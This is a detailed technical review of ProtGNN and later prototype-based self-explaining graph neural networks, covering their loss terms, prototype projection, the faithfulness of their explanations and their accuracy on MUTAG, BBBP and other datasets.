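ProtoPNet compares patches with patches, whereas ProtGNN compares the embedding of a whole graph with a prototype vector that, after projection, is the embedding of a small subgraph. A molecule can therefore contain a prototype exactly and still have a low similarity to it. The four-atom fragment from the worked example, a carbon bonded to a nitro group, has the pooled embedding (10, 12). If one prototype is the nitro group alone, whose embedding is (7, 10), the squared distance is 3² + 2² = 13, and the similarity is only 0.07.

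Part of the difference comes from the carbon's own embedding and part from its effect on the nitrogen and the oxygens. With maximum pooling instead of sum pooling, the two embeddings are (4, 4) and (3, 4), so the similarity is 0.69, still far below 9.21.

A trained encoder can do better, because it can learn weights under which atoms outside the important motif hardly affect the embedding. Zhang and colleagues plot the embeddings of molecules from BBBP, which are classified by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier, and the prototypes lie near the centres of the groups. This suggests that the encoder placed whole molecules near its prototypes. But the plot uses t-SNE, which flattens many dimensions into two and distorts distances, so it is weak evidence of how close they are. A high similarity score still means only that two vectors are close, so a molecule can score high without containing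 the prototype's subgraph.

### The four terms of the loss

Training minimises a sum of four terms:

$$\text{Loss} = \text{CrsEnt} + 0.10\,\text{Clst} + 0.05\,\text{Sep} + 0.01\,\text{Div}$$

The first is the ordinary cross-entropy, which penalises wrong predictions. The cluster and separation costs come from *This Looks Like That*. For n training graphs with embeddings $h_i$ and labels $y_i$, and with $P_c$ for the prototypes of class c, they are

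$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_{p \in P_{y_i}} \lVert h_i - p\rVert^2, \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_{p \notin P_{y_i}} \lVert h_i - p\rVert^2$$

The cluster cost pulls each graph towards the nearest prototype of its own class, and the separation cost pushes it away from the nearest prototype of any other class. If the molecule in the example is mutagenic, its cross-entropy is 0.17, its cluster cost adds 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.01, and its separation cost subtracts 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, for a total of 0.13.

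As written, the separation cost has no lower limit. If all vectors in the example become four times as long, every squared distance grows 16-fold. The probability of the correct class falls from 0.85 to 0.60, but the molecule's total loss also falls, from 0.13 to −0.14, because the separation cost now subtracts 0.80. ProtoPNet can lower its loss this way only to a limited extent, because a sigmoid keeps every number in its patch vectors between 0 and 1. ProtGNN's main safeguard is early stopping, which ends training based on accuracy on a separate validation set.

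The fourth term discourages near-duplicate prototypes within a class:

$$\text{Div} = \sum_c \sum_{p \neq q \in P_c} \max\big(0, \cos(p, q) - 0.3\big)$$

Ming and colleagues found the same problem of duplicate prototypes, but they use distance for both their similarity score and their penalty. ProtGNN measures similarity by distance and diversity by angle, and the two can disagree. It penalises the prototypes (1, 0) and (10, 0) because they point the same way, although an input near one has almost no similarity to the other. It does not penalise (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), which are at right angles but so close together that most inputs would be almost equally similar to both.

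The digit classifier of Li and colleagues had another term, which kept each prototype vector close to at least one training example. ProtGNN has no such term. Its cluster cost acts only on the prototype nearest to each graph, so a prototype that is never the nearest can end up far from all the training data. ProtGNN relies on projection to move such prototypes back to the training data.

### Projection: finding a subgraph to draw

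Projection replaces each prototype vector with the embedding of the nearest subgraph in any training graph of the same class. ProtoPNet can check all 49 patches of a photograph, but a graph has far too many subgraphs to check them all. ProtGNN therefore uses almost the same Monte Carlo tree search as SubgraphX. The search prunes outer nodes first, starting with those that have the fewest neighbours, so that the remaining subgraph stays connected. The reward is the subgraph's similarity to the prototype vector, rather than its Shapley value as in SubgraphX.

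At each step, the search chooses the removal a with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + \lambda\, R(a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b C(b)}}{1 + C(a)}$$

R(a) is the similarity of the subgraph left after removal a. C(a) counts how often the search has chosen a before, and Q(a) is the average similarity it reached at the end of those attempts. The sum runs over all removals available at that step. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 5. Suppose the search has removed atom A three times, with Q = 2.0 and R = 1.5, and atom B once, with Q = 1.8 and R = 1.2. Then A scores 2.0 + 5 × 1.5 × 2/4 = 5.75 and B scores 1.8 + 5 × 1.2 × 2/2 = 7.8, so the search tries B next, even though A has the higher average. As the counts grow, the second term shrinks and the choice depends more on Q.

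The search runs 20 times per graph, considers at most ten removals at each step, and stops when five nodes are left. If it removes one atom at a time, a nitro group, which has only three atoms, can appear in a prototype only with at least two other atoms.

The search also probably skips some training graphs, although the definition requires it to cover them all. BBBP has 2,039 molecules, about 1,630 of them for training. Searching each one for the five prototypes of its class would mean over 8,000 searches per projection. Yet training ProtGNN on BBBP took only 328 seconds longer than training a plain GCN. Even with a single projection, that leaves 0.04 seconds per search, and a search can run the encoder hundreds of times. If the search did skip some molecules, a drawn prototype is the nearest subgraph it found, which may not be the nearest one in the data.

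SubgraphX and ProtGNN also differ in how they treat nodes outside the subgraph. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* keeps them in the graph and sets their features to zero, on the grounds that graphs are very sensitive to changes in structure. ProtGNN cuts the subgraph out and encodes it alone, so each projected prototype is the embedding of a fragment, which is unlike the whole molecules the encoder was trained on.

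### Whether a prototype can drift from its drawing

Right after projection, the prototype vector and the embedding of the drawn subgraph are identical. They stay identical only if training then stops or leaves both unchanged. The published training algorithm shows when that happens.

In every epoch, or pass through the training data, ProtGNN updates the encoder and the prototype vectors to reduce the loss. After epoch 100, it follows these updates with a projection every 50 epochs, for eight projections from epoch 150 to epoch 500. Between projections, a vector can drift away from the embedding of the subgraph drawn for it, because no term in the loss keeps them close. The updates change the vector directly, and they change the embedding by changing the encoder.

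A run that lasts all 500 epochs ends with a projection, so the drawings of its prototypes match their vectors exactly. But Zhang and colleagues use early stopping, which can end training in any epoch. A model from epoch 349, for example, has had 49 epochs of updates since its last projection. Before epoch 150 there is no projection at all, so the prototype vectors need not correspond to any real subgraph. Of the 351 epochs from 150 to 500, only eight end with an exact match. Selecting models by validation accuracy could make those eight less likely to be chosen, because projection moves the vectors away from the positions that training found.

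Even a small drift matters because the similarity function is steep near zero distance. If the vector and the subgraph's embedding move 0.1 apart, the squared distance is 0.01, and their similarity drops from 9.21 to 4.61. Zhang and colleagues used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.005, which typically moves each number by at most about 0.005 per update, so twenty updates in the same direction would be enough to create that gap. The algorithm allows drift, but successive updates often cancel out late in training, so the actual drift could be much smaller.

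Anyone with a trained model could measure the drift by encoding each drawn subgraph with the final network and checking whether its similarity to its own prototype is still 9.21. Drift is also easy to prevent. Chen and colleagues follow projection with a stage that changes only the last layer's weights, which leaves the patch vectors and prototypes unchanged. When a person has chosen the prototypes, Ming and colleagues recompute each prototype vector from its sequence whenever the encoder changes, so the vector always matches the sequence.

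### ProtGNN+: finding the matching part of the input

ProtGNN gives a similarity between the whole input and each prototype but does not say which part of the input is similar. ProtGNN+ adds a small network that selects a part for each prototype. It gives the edge between nodes i and j the weight

$$e_{ij} = \sigma\big(\text{MLP}([z_i; z_j; p_k])\big)$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the embeddings of the two nodes, $p_k$ is the prototype vector, and MLP is a three-layer neural network. PGExplainer computes its edge weights in nearly the same way, and both methods treat the edges as independent of one another, a simplification that *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* takes from a standard model of random graphs. Their training goals differ. PGExplainer learns to preserve the GNN's prediction, while the ProtGNN+ sampler learns to maximise

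$$\text{sim}\big(p_k, f(G_s)\big) - 0.01 \times \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum e_{ij} - 10\Big)$$

Here $f(G_s)$ is the embedding of the selected part. The second term imposes a penalty of 0.01 for each unit of edge weight beyond a budget of ten. This is mild, since five extra bonds add a penalty of 0.05, less than the 0.054 gained by reducing the squared distance from 1 to 0.9.

ProtGNN+ then computes the similarity and the class from the embedding of the selected part instead of that of the whole graph. This deals with the mismatch in the nitro example. If the sampler selects the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds for the nitro prototype, ProtGNN+ compares the nitro group with itself, and the similarity rises from 0.07 to 9.21.

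The sampler runs for every prototype, including those of the wrong class. Even in a harmless molecule, it looks for the part that most resembles each mutagenic prototype, so the explanation always highlights something. The similarity score is therefore as important as the highlighted part.

Tree search could also find the matching parts, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the graph, whereas the sampler's is proportional to the number of edges. ProtGNN+ starts training the sampler at epoch 200, when the encoder and prototypes should have settled, and from then on alternates between updating the main network and updating the sampler. It still uses tree search for projection, which Zhang and colleagues say keeps the optimisation stable.

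### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Because ProtGNN+ computes its scores from selected parts, it might misclassify a graph that ProtGNN classifies correctly. Theorem 1 gives conditions under which this cannot happen when both use the same encoder. Let d be the distance from the whole graph's embedding to a prototype, m the number of prototypes per class, and δ any number between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes that:

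- for every prototype of the correct class, d is at most √(1−δ), and pruning moves the graph's embedding by at most (√(1+δ) − 1)d;
- for every other prototype, pruning moves the embedding by at most θd − √ε, where θ is the smaller of √(1+δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2−δ);
- the weights in the last layer are still 1 and 0.

If the scores of the top two classes then differ by at least 2m log((1+δ)(2−δ)), the prediction stays the same.

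Each similarity equals log(d² + 1) − log(d² + ε), and the proof bounds how much pruning can change it. For the correct class, pruning can multiply d² by at most 1+δ, so the second logarithm rises by at most log(1+δ). The first logarithm falls by at most log(2−δ), because d² + 1 starts no higher than 2−δ and cannot go below 1. Each similarity therefore falls by at most log((1+δ)(2−δ)). Each class has m prototypes, and a rival class can gain as much as the correct class loses, which gives the factor 2m.

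With five prototypes per class and δ = 0.5, the guarantee requires a margin of 10 × log 2.25, or about 8.1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9997 when there are two classes. For any δ, the required margin is at least 10 × log 2, or about 6.9, which still corresponds to a probability of 0.999. The molecule in the worked example has a margin of only 1.7, so the guarantee does not cover it.

The assumptions are even harder to meet than the margin. With δ = 0.5, all five prototypes of the correct class must lie within 0.71 of the input, while the diversity term pushes them apart. Pruning may move the embedding by at most 0.22 times the distance to each of these prototypes, so never by more than 0.16. In the nitro example, pruning moved it by √13, or about 3.6. The sampler also conflicts with this limit, because it is trained to move the embedding as close to each prototype as it can, however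 far away the whole graph's embedding was.

The theorem essentially means that if pruning barely changes the embedding, it will not change a very confident prediction. Chen and colleagues had proved the same inequality for a different step, the projection of prototypes in ProtoPNet. The assumption is more natural there because the cluster cost encourages training patches to lie close to prototypes. Zhang and colleagues say that ProtGNN+'s accuracy verifies the theorem empirically. Similar accuracy is a good result for ProtGNN+, but testing the theorem would also require measuring how far pruning moved the embeddings and how large the margins were.

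### The global part and the local part

After training, the prototypes and their class weights are the same for every input, so they form ProtGNN's global explanation. In the two-class example, this explanation is four drawn subgraphs and the class that each one supports. The local explanation of a prediction is the input's similarity to each prototype, multiplied by that prototype's class weights. For the example molecule, the first mutagenic prototype supplied 2.40 of the 2.62 points for "mutagenic". ProtGNN+ also shows which part of the molecule it matched with each prototype.

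The weights belong in the global explanation because training can change them. A prototype that began with a weight of 1 for "mutagenic" may end with a much smaller one, or gain a weight for "harmless". Ming and colleagues forbid negative weights, so that each prototype can only count in favour of a class. Zhang and colleagues don't mention this restriction.

ProtGNN computes every prediction as a sum over the same few prototypes, so its global and local explanations are more closely connected than a post-hoc prototype and a post-hoc mask are. A person who knows a graph's distances to the prototypes can reproduce its predicted class exactly.

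The distances are hard to explain because they come from the encoder, an ordinary GNN that is no easier to understand than any other. People have to assume that graphs that look alike are also close in the embedding space. Ming and colleagues tested that assumption on restaurant reviews by showing people a review and three prototypes and asking which prototype expressed the most similar sentiment. The prototype that the network rated most similar was also the most popular answer for 62 per cent of the questions, excluding those where most people chose "none of the above". An individual person agreed with the most popular answer 67 per cent of the time, so the network did nearly as well as a person. However, short reviews are much easier to compare by eye than molecules.

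The additive form also limits which rules ProtGNN+ can express. In BAMultiShapes, for example, a graph is positive if it contains exactly two motifs. A house has six edges and a 3 × 3 grid has 12, so a prototype containing both would far exceed the sampler's budget of ten edges, and the natural solution would be one prototype per motif. But each motif would then have to raise the positive score, so a third would raise it again when it should make the graph negative. Monotonic networks have the same difficulty. Only prototypes that contain several motifs could represent the exception, and those need larger subgraphs than the budget encourages.

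### Accuracy and training time

Zhang and colleagues compared ProtGNN with plain versions of the same networks on five datasets. Graph-SST2 and Graph-Twitter represent sentences as graphs of words, labelled by sentiment. In BA-Shape, the network classifies each node by its position in a house-shaped subgraph planted in the graph. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy of the plain network, ProtGNN and ProtGNN+, averaged over three runs.

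| Dataset | GCN | GIN | Graph attention network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 73.3 / 76.7 / 73.3 | 93.3 / 90.7 / 91.7 | 75.0 / 78.3 / 81.7 |
| BBBP | 84.6 / 89.4 / 88.0 | 86.2 / 86.5 / 85.9 | 83.0 / 85.9 / 85.5 |
| Graph-SST2 | 89.7 / 89.9 / 89.0 | 92.2 / 92.0 / 92.3 | 88.1 / 89.1 / 88.7 |
| Graph-Twitter | 67.5 / 68.9 / 66.1 | 66.2 / 75.2 / 76.5 | 69.6 / 64.8 / 66.4 |
| BA-Shape | 91.9 / 95.7 / 94.3 | 92.9 / 95.2 / 95.5 | 92.9 / 93.4 / 93.2 |

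ProtGNN had the higher average accuracy in 12 of the 15 comparisons with a plain network, and ProtGNN+ in nine. Prototypes evidently don't reduce accuracy much. Whether they improve it is much less certain, because most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

The MUTAG results are particularly noisy because the test set is a tenth of 188 molecules, or about 19. Eight of the nine MUTAG averages are consistent with three runs on test sets of 20, where each molecule changes the accuracy of a single run by 5 points and the average by 1.7 points. On that basis, the plain GIN's 93.3 per cent is 56 correct answers out of 60. ProtGNN's 90.7 per cent falls between 54 and 55 correct answers, so it may be a misprint. Its apparent loss of accuracy relative to the plain GIN is one or two molecules.

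On BBBP, which has about 200 test molecules, ProtGNN raised the GCN's accuracy from 84.6 to 89.4 per cent. The standard deviations over the three runs were 3.4 and 4.1 points, so the gain is only about one and a half times its standard error. The clearest improvement was the GIN's 9-point gain on Graph-Twitter, although the plain GIN was the weakest of the three plain networks there.

Training takes longer. On BBBP, with one graphics processor, the times were:

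| Model | Training time |
|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 177.9 seconds |
| ProtGNN | 506.3 seconds |
| ProtGNN+ | 632.7 seconds |
| ProtGNN+ with tree search instead of the sampler | More than 2 hours |

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of ProtGNN's extra time to the tree search in projection. With the sampler, ProtGNN+ trains at least 11 times faster than it would with tree search throughout.

Zhang and colleagues support the explanations themselves only with examples. On MUTAG, they show that the prototypes for "mutagenic" contain nitro groups and carbon rings, and that ProtGNN+ matches them with a nitro group and part of a ring in the input. They regard this as agreement with chemistry. But MUTAG's non-mutagenic molecules also contain nitro groups and carbon rings, so these examples would look just as plausible if the network used something else to distinguish the classes.

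They also compare ProtGNN+ with GNNExplainer and PGExplainer on one molecule and one BA-Shape node. ProtGNN+ highlights the nitro group and the house motif, while the other two methods miss parts of them. Two examples are too few to show which method is generally better, and the comparison includes no fidelity scores. They also judge each explanation by how well it matches the expected motif, rather than by whether it shows what the network used. Later researchers have tested ProtGNN's explanations with numerical measures.

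## Prototype networks after ProtGNN

ProtGNN compares a whole graph with prototypes that represent small fragments, and it can visualize a prototype only after a slow search for a similar training subgraph. Later designs still classify graphs by their similarity to prototypes, but they change what the network compares, how it finds its prototypes, or both, and some fix one weakness but introduce another.

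### Selecting a subgraph before the comparison

Seo, Kim and Park (2023), in *Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck*, blame ProtGNN's poor prototypes on its whole-graph embedding. That embedding reflects every atom, so common structures such as carbon rings can crowd out a nitro group. They show a mutagenic molecule for which ProtGNN's prototype graphs contain many rings but no nitro group. Their own network, PGIB, first selects part of the input and then compares that part with the prototypes:

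1. A GNN computes an embedding for every node.
2. A small network gives each node a probability of being kept.
3. PGIB keeps or discards each node at random, using that probability. It replaces a discarded node's embedding with noise that has the same mean and spread as the graph's node embeddings.
4. PGIB pools the results into one vector and measures its similarity to each prototype vector with ProtGNN's formula.

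The noise hides a discarded atom's own embedding, but it is added after message passing, when the atom has already influenced its neighbours. In the four-atom fragment, the nitrogen's embedding still includes the carbon's contribution after the carbon is discarded. With maximum pooling, the selected nitro group would usually have the embedding (4, 4), the same as the whole fragment, while a nitro group encoded alone has (3, 4). The similarity would therefore stay at 0.69. ProtGNN+ would get a perfect match because it encodes the selected part by itself.

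PGIB learns which nodes to keep from the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing data while preserving what a task needs. For a graph G with label Y and a selected subgraph $G_{sub}$, the objective is

$$\min\; -I(Y; G_{sub}) + \beta\, I(G; G_{sub})$$

where I is mutual information and β sets the balance. The first term rewards a subgraph that predicts the label, and the second penalises one that preserves much else about the graph. A carbon ring that occurs in both classes adds to the penalty and does little to predict the label, so PGIB should discard it.

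To bring in the prototypes $G_p$, Seo and colleagues expand the first quantity:

$$I(Y; G_{sub}) = I(Y; G_{sub}, G_p) - I(G_p; Y, G_{sub}) + I(G_{sub}; G_p)$$

PGIB maximises the first and last terms on the right, so that the subgraph and the prototypes together predict the label and resemble each other. Seo and colleagues dropped the middle term. Keeping it would have removed information about the label and the subgraph from the prototypes and made them harder to interpret. But without it, PGIB no longer optimises the information bottleneck. The derivation is also loose because the prototype vectors are the same for every input, and a constant has no mutual information with anything. In practice, the last term has much the same effect as ProtGNN's cluster and separation costs. This is clearest in the variant PGIB-cont, which raises each subgraph's similarity to prototypes of its own class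 relative to those of other classes.

PGIB starts with seven prototypes per class and, during training, merges those that give nearly the same scores to all the training subgraphs. For example, if one prototype scores 2.4, 0.7 and 0.2 on three subgraphs and another scores 2.3, 0.7 and 0.3, PGIB would probably delete one and add its class weights to the other's. This works better than ProtGNN's penalty on small angles because it compares prototypes by the same similarity scores that the network uses to classify.

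The most serious problem is in the last layer, which receives both the similarity scores and the embedding of the selected subgraph. Training could give the similarities weights near zero, and the model would then classify from the embedding alone, with no effect from the prototypes. Seo and colleagues explain predictions by adding up the points that each prototype contributes, but this sum leaves out the embedding's contribution. Their derivation justifies predicting the label from the similarities alone, without the embedding. Liu and colleagues blame the embedding input for PGIB's poor results in their masking test.

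PGIB's own fidelity tests evaluate the selected subgraph, not the prototypes, and do not include ProtGNN. On four molecular properties, keeping only the half of the nodes that PGIB rated most important lowered accuracy by 38 to 54 percentage points, and removing that half lowered it by 64 to 80. With merging, PGIB matched or beat every competitor on both measures. But the selected subgraph is hardly sufficient for the predictions if accuracy falls by at least 38 points when the network receives nothing else, although some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar input.

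### Comparing prototypes with single nodes

Ragno, La Rosa and Capobianco (2022), in *Prototype-Based Interpretable Graph Neural Networks*, avoid the mismatch between wholes and parts more directly. They adapt ProtoPNet, an image classifier that compares patches with prototypes, by treating each node's embedding as a patch. The network compares every node with every prototype and keeps the highest similarity for each prototype. The last layer classifies the graph using only those similarities.

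This works well in the nitro example. After two rounds of message passing, the nitrogen's embedding is (4, 4), and it is the same in any larger molecule where the nitro group is bonded to a carbon whose other neighbours are carbons or hydrogens. A prototype at (4, 4) would therefore match all of those molecules perfectly. The search is also much smaller, since a molecule of 30 atoms has only 30 node embeddings.

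The drawback is that the number of rounds fixes the size of the pattern. With two rounds, a carbon in a six-carbon ring receives information from only five of the ring's atoms, including itself, so its embedding cannot show that the ring closes. Everything within range also affects the match. If the carbon next to the nitro group also has an oxygen neighbour, the nitrogen's embedding becomes (4, 5) and the similarity falls from 9.21 to 0.69.

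Ragno and colleagues also adapt TesNet, another image classifier, which measures similarity with an inner product instead of a distance and trains the prototypes of each class to be at right angles to one another. This makes the diversity penalty consistent with the similarity measure. They report that their networks were at least as accurate as the corresponding GNNs without prototypes.

### Generating prototypes instead of finding them

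ProtGNN's prototypes can only be subgraphs that occur in the training data, and it is possible that none of these is very typical of the class. Dai and Wang (2022) make this objection in *Towards Prototype-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network* and propose PxGNN, which generates its prototype graphs. Each prototype is a set of vectors, one for each node in the prototype graph. A generator converts each vector into node features, then uses the features of each pair of nodes to compute a weight for the edge between them.

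An encoder turns each training graph into node embeddings, and the generator learns to rebuild the graph from them. To choose starting points for the prototypes, PxGNN clusters the embeddings of the graphs in each predicted class and takes the real graph nearest each cluster's centre. Training can then change the prototype vectors, with a penalty for moving them far from these starting points.

To classify an input, PxGNN generates the prototype graphs, encodes them with the same encoder as the input, and measures how similar their embeddings are to the input's. It then adds up the weights of the nearest prototypes in each class, giving closer prototypes more weight. For example, if the three nearest have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the second is harmless, the probability of "mutagenic" is 0.7.

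This removes the drift between vector and drawing that ProtGNN's projection allows, because the generated graph is itself an input to the prediction. However, the drawing still does not exactly match the computation. The network encodes edges with fractional weights, and the generated features can also be fractional (an atom might be 70 per cent carbon and 30 per cent nitrogen), but a drawing has to round both.

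The generator may also contribute less to the structure than the drawings suggest. As Dai and Wang define it, an edge's weight depends only on the features of its two nodes. In a ring of six carbons with identical features, all 15 pairs of atoms would get the same weight, say 0.5. PxGNN keeps an edge from the starting graph if its weight exceeds 0.2 but adds a new edge only if its weight exceeds 0.8. It would keep the ring's six edges and add none of the other nine, so the ring would come entirely from the starting graph. The generator still seems to help overall, since accuracy and prototype quality fell when the researchers fixed the prototypes at their starting points.

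Dai and Wang measured the quality of each prototype by how confidently a separately trained GNN assigned it to its class. On MUTAG, the average confidence was 94.5 per cent for PxGNN and 55.9 per cent for ProtGNN. This test favours PxGNN because its prototypes start as complete molecules, while ProtGNN's are fragments unlike anything the GNN saw in training. PxGNN also goes back to comparing whole graphs, so it can name the most similar prototype but can't show which part of the input matched.

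### Replacing tree search with random walks

GraphOracle avoids the tree search by collecting candidate subgraphs before training. It starts random walks of nine or ten steps from the nodes with the most neighbours. The nodes that a walk visits, with all the edges between them, form one subgraph. These subgraphs replace prototypes, and they need no projection because they come from real graphs.

For a graph G and a subgraph S with embeddings $z_G$ and $z_S$, GraphOracle computes the graph's dependence on the subgraph as

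$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_G - z_S\rVert^2}{2}\right)$$

The classifier receives a long list of these values, one per subgraph. Despite its name, this dependence measures only how close two embeddings are. Because GraphOracle pools by summing, the squared distance between the four-atom fragment and the nitro group is 13, and the fragment's dependence on the nitro group inside it is 0.0015. GraphOracle therefore still compares wholes with parts, as ProtGNN does.

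Liu and colleagues read the class patterns from the classifier's last weight matrix, which has one row for each class and as many columns as there are subgraphs. They explain each class by the subgraphs with the largest weights in its row. This is straightforward for a one-layer classifier, where each weight connects one subgraph to one class, but the experiments used two layers. The last matrix therefore connects hidden units to classes, and each hidden unit can combine the values of all the subgraphs. Nothing in the training objective makes the seventh hidden unit correspond to the seventh subgraph, so the weights may rank the subgraphs wrongly.

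GraphOracle also classifies each subgraph by itself and penalises uncertain answers, so that every subgraph points clearly to one class. This makes the explanations sharper but could also make them misleading. For example, a carbon ring that is equally common in both classes should get an uncertain answer, but the penalty pushes it towards one class.

On MUTAG, GraphOracle's top subgraph for mutagenic molecules contains a nitro group, and its top subgraph for harmless ones is a carbon chain with no nitro group. Liu and colleagues consider this correct, although MUTAG's harmless molecules contain nitro groups too.

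GraphOracle's gain in speed is clearer. It was at least twice as fast as every other class-level method in the paper's comparison, including ProtGNN and PGIB, which both spend much of their training time on tree search.

### Patterns larger than a motif

Some classes depend on the arrangement of large parts of a graph. Enzymes, for example, tend to have longer loops and tighter packing than other proteins, and these differences may be visible only across dozens or hundreds of amino acids. *Unveiling Global Interactive Patterns across Graphs* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces GIP, a network for such patterns. GIP groups the nodes into clusters and compares the arrangement of the clusters with learned prototype graphs.

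A small network assigns each node to the clusters with probabilities that add up to 1. Training favours clusters with few edges between them and prevents one cluster from absorbing every node. If A is the adjacency matrix and S is the table of assignments, the connections between clusters are

$$A' = S^{\top} A S$$

If two triangles are joined by one edge and each triangle is a cluster, A′ has 6 in both diagonal positions, because each triangle's three edges are counted in both directions. The other entries are 1, for the edge between the clusters. GIP removes weak connections, which leaves a much smaller graph with one node per cluster.

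GIP's prototypes are also small graphs. Their node features are learned, and another network computes their edges from those features. A random-walk kernel, like the one in graph kernel networks, scores each prototype's similarity to the reduced input, and the last layer receives only these scores. The prototypes need neither projection nor a separately trained generator, because the network's parameters already define graphs that people can draw.

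Such a drawing still doesn't show what each cluster contains. A ring of eight nodes in a prototype means eight clusters connected in a ring, but each cluster is just a vector. *Subgraph Concept Networks* (2026) notes that prototype methods, including GIP, do not work at several levels of detail at once. GIP alone therefore can't show both the arrangement of an enzyme's parts and the structure of each part.

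Wang and colleagues built two datasets to test GIP. Each graph contains 8 to 15 random communities of 10 to 200 nodes. In GraphCycle, the label is whether the communities form a ring, and in GraphFive it is which of five shapes they form. GIP's accuracy was 82.5 per cent on GraphCycle and 60.4 per cent on GraphFive, against 78.1 and 56.6 for ProtGNN. The best standard GNNs reached 81.2 and 59.5, so GIP gained only about a point over them on tasks designed for it.

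GIP's explanations were also closer to the true arrangement on GraphCycle, with an average similarity of 0.89 compared with 0.64 for ProtGNN's. But the measure was a random-walk kernel, the same kind of similarity that GIP uses in training. ProtGNN was also unlikely to do well on GraphCycle, because it looks for local subgraphs and both classes there have the same local structure.

Training GIP was 10 to 45 times faster than training ProtGNN. On MUTAG, it took under eight minutes, compared with about two and a half hours for ProtGNN.

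### Built-in edits instead of prototypes

A network can also learn a global explanation that consists of edits. *Towards Global Counterfactual-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, He and Li, 2026) introduced GCSGNN, which learns a few edits that should turn graphs of an undesired class into graphs of a desired one. An edit overwrites certain positions in the graph's embedding with fixed numbers, and a decoder converts the changed embedding back into a graph. The encoder, classifier, decoder and edits train together.

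The small network from the worked example gives the nitro fragment, whose embedding is (10, 12), a score of 1.0 for "mutagenic". If an edit sets the second number to 2, the score falls to −1.0 and the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27. The same edit would fail on a molecule with the embedding (25, 12), because its score would still be 0.5 after the edit. GCSGNN therefore learns several edits and measures their coverage, the share of undesired graphs that at least one edit converts to the desired class. An edit counts as successful only if the network also classifies the decoded graph in that class.

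On MUTAG, GCSGNN's coverage was 99.8 per cent, compared with 34.5 per cent for GCFExplainer, which finds global counterfactuals after training. But GCSGNN's counterfactual graphs were further from the originals, with an average distance of 14.2 against 8.8. Some of that distance may come from the decoder, which has to rebuild the whole molecule and may change parts the edit should have left alone. The researchers also adapted ProtGNN to produce counterfactuals and found zero coverage on four of five datasets. ProtGNN wasn't designed for this task, so the result is only a weak criticism of it.

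Training the edits with the network made a large difference, since coverage fell most when the researchers trained the counterfactual parts after the network. But the classifier predicts directly from the unedited embedding, so removing the edits from the finished network would change no prediction. GCSGNN is therefore self-explaining in a weaker sense than ProtGNN. The edits are also just positions and numbers, which people can interpret only by comparing graphs before and after. In a case study on handwritten digits, one edit turned wide zeros into ones by adding a vertical stroke and fading the loop, and another suited narrow zeros.

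### Accuracy compared with ProtGNN

Four of these studies tested both their new design and ProtGNN on MUTAG. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, along with each study's best result for a standard GNN.

| Study | Standard GNN | ProtGNN | New design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | 80.5 | 80.5 | PGIB: 85.0 |
| Dai and Wang | 87.1 | 84.6 | PxGNN: 87.1 |
| Liu and colleagues | 88.0 | 78.0 | GraphOracle: 91.0 |
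| Wang and colleagues | 86.5 | 81.7 | GIP: 92.1 |

The new design beat ProtGNN in every comparison, but ProtGNN's accuracy varied by 6.6 points between studies, which is more than the gains reported for PGIB and PxGNN. PGIB's result is also uncertain. Its paper lists the accuracy with maximum pooling as 85.0 per cent in the main results and 80.5 in a second table, with the same standard deviation, so one figure is probably a misprint. When Liu and colleagues ran PGIB on MUTAG, they got 75.0.

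Larger datasets give better evidence. On NCI1, which has 4,110 molecules, PGIB reached 77.7 per cent and PGIB-cont 78.3, against 74.1 for ProtGNN and 75.0 for a plain GIN. PGIB's average lead over ProtGNN across ten runs is nearly four times its standard error. GraphOracle did worse than ProtGNN on Mutagenicity, with 76.1 per cent against 80.4, but better on BACE, a set of 1,513 possible drug molecules, with 83.4 against 79.6. PxGNN's largest gain over ProtGNN was on the citation network Cora, with 82.0 against 75.2, but ProtGNN was designed to classify graphs, and Dai and Wang had to adapt it to classify nodes.

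Liu and colleagues tuned GraphOracle's settings for each dataset but ran PGIB with its default settings. On BA-2Motifs, PGIB was 54.0 per cent accurate, which is close to guessing, while a plain GIN reached 99.8 per cent. PGIB uses a GIN as its encoder, so its training probably failed.

### What each design compares and draws

| Design | What the network compares | How people see the prototype | Can the prediction bypass it? |
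|---|---|---|---|
| ProtGNN | Whole graph with prototype vectors | Nearest training subgraph, by tree search | No |
| PGIB | Selected nodes with prototype vectors | Nearest training subgraph, by tree search | Yes, through the subgraph's embedding |
| Ragno and colleagues | Each node with prototype vectors | Surroundings of a matching node | No |
| PxGNN | Whole graph with generated graphs | Generated graph, after rounding | No |
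| GraphOracle | Whole graph with random-walk subgraphs | The subgraph itself | No, but a hidden layer mixes the subgraphs |
| GIP | Graph of clusters with learned graphs | The learned graph, after rounding | No |
| GCSGNN | Nothing, since it has edits instead of prototypes | Graphs before and after an edit | Yes, it never uses the edits |

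## Whether learned prototypes explain the predictions

Zhang and colleagues write that ProtGNN's explanations take part in its computation and are "always faithful" to its decisions. This is true of the similarity scores, since the network adds them up to make its prediction. But people look at drawings of subgraphs, and three premises are needed to carry faithfulness over from the scores to the drawings:

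1. The prediction depends on the input only through its similarities to the prototype vectors.
2. Each prototype vector stands for the subgraph drawn for it.
3. Graphs with close embeddings are alike in ways that people can see.

If all three premises are true, someone who compares a molecule with the drawings is following the same steps as the network. If premise 2 or 3 is false, the scores remain faithful, but the drawings may suggest the wrong reason for them.

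### A prediction made from similarities alone

ProtGNN satisfies premise 1 by design. With two classes and five prototypes for each, its last layer receives only ten similarity scores, so two molecules with the same ten scores always get the same prediction. PGIB does not satisfy premise 1, because its last layer also receives the embedding of the selected subgraph.

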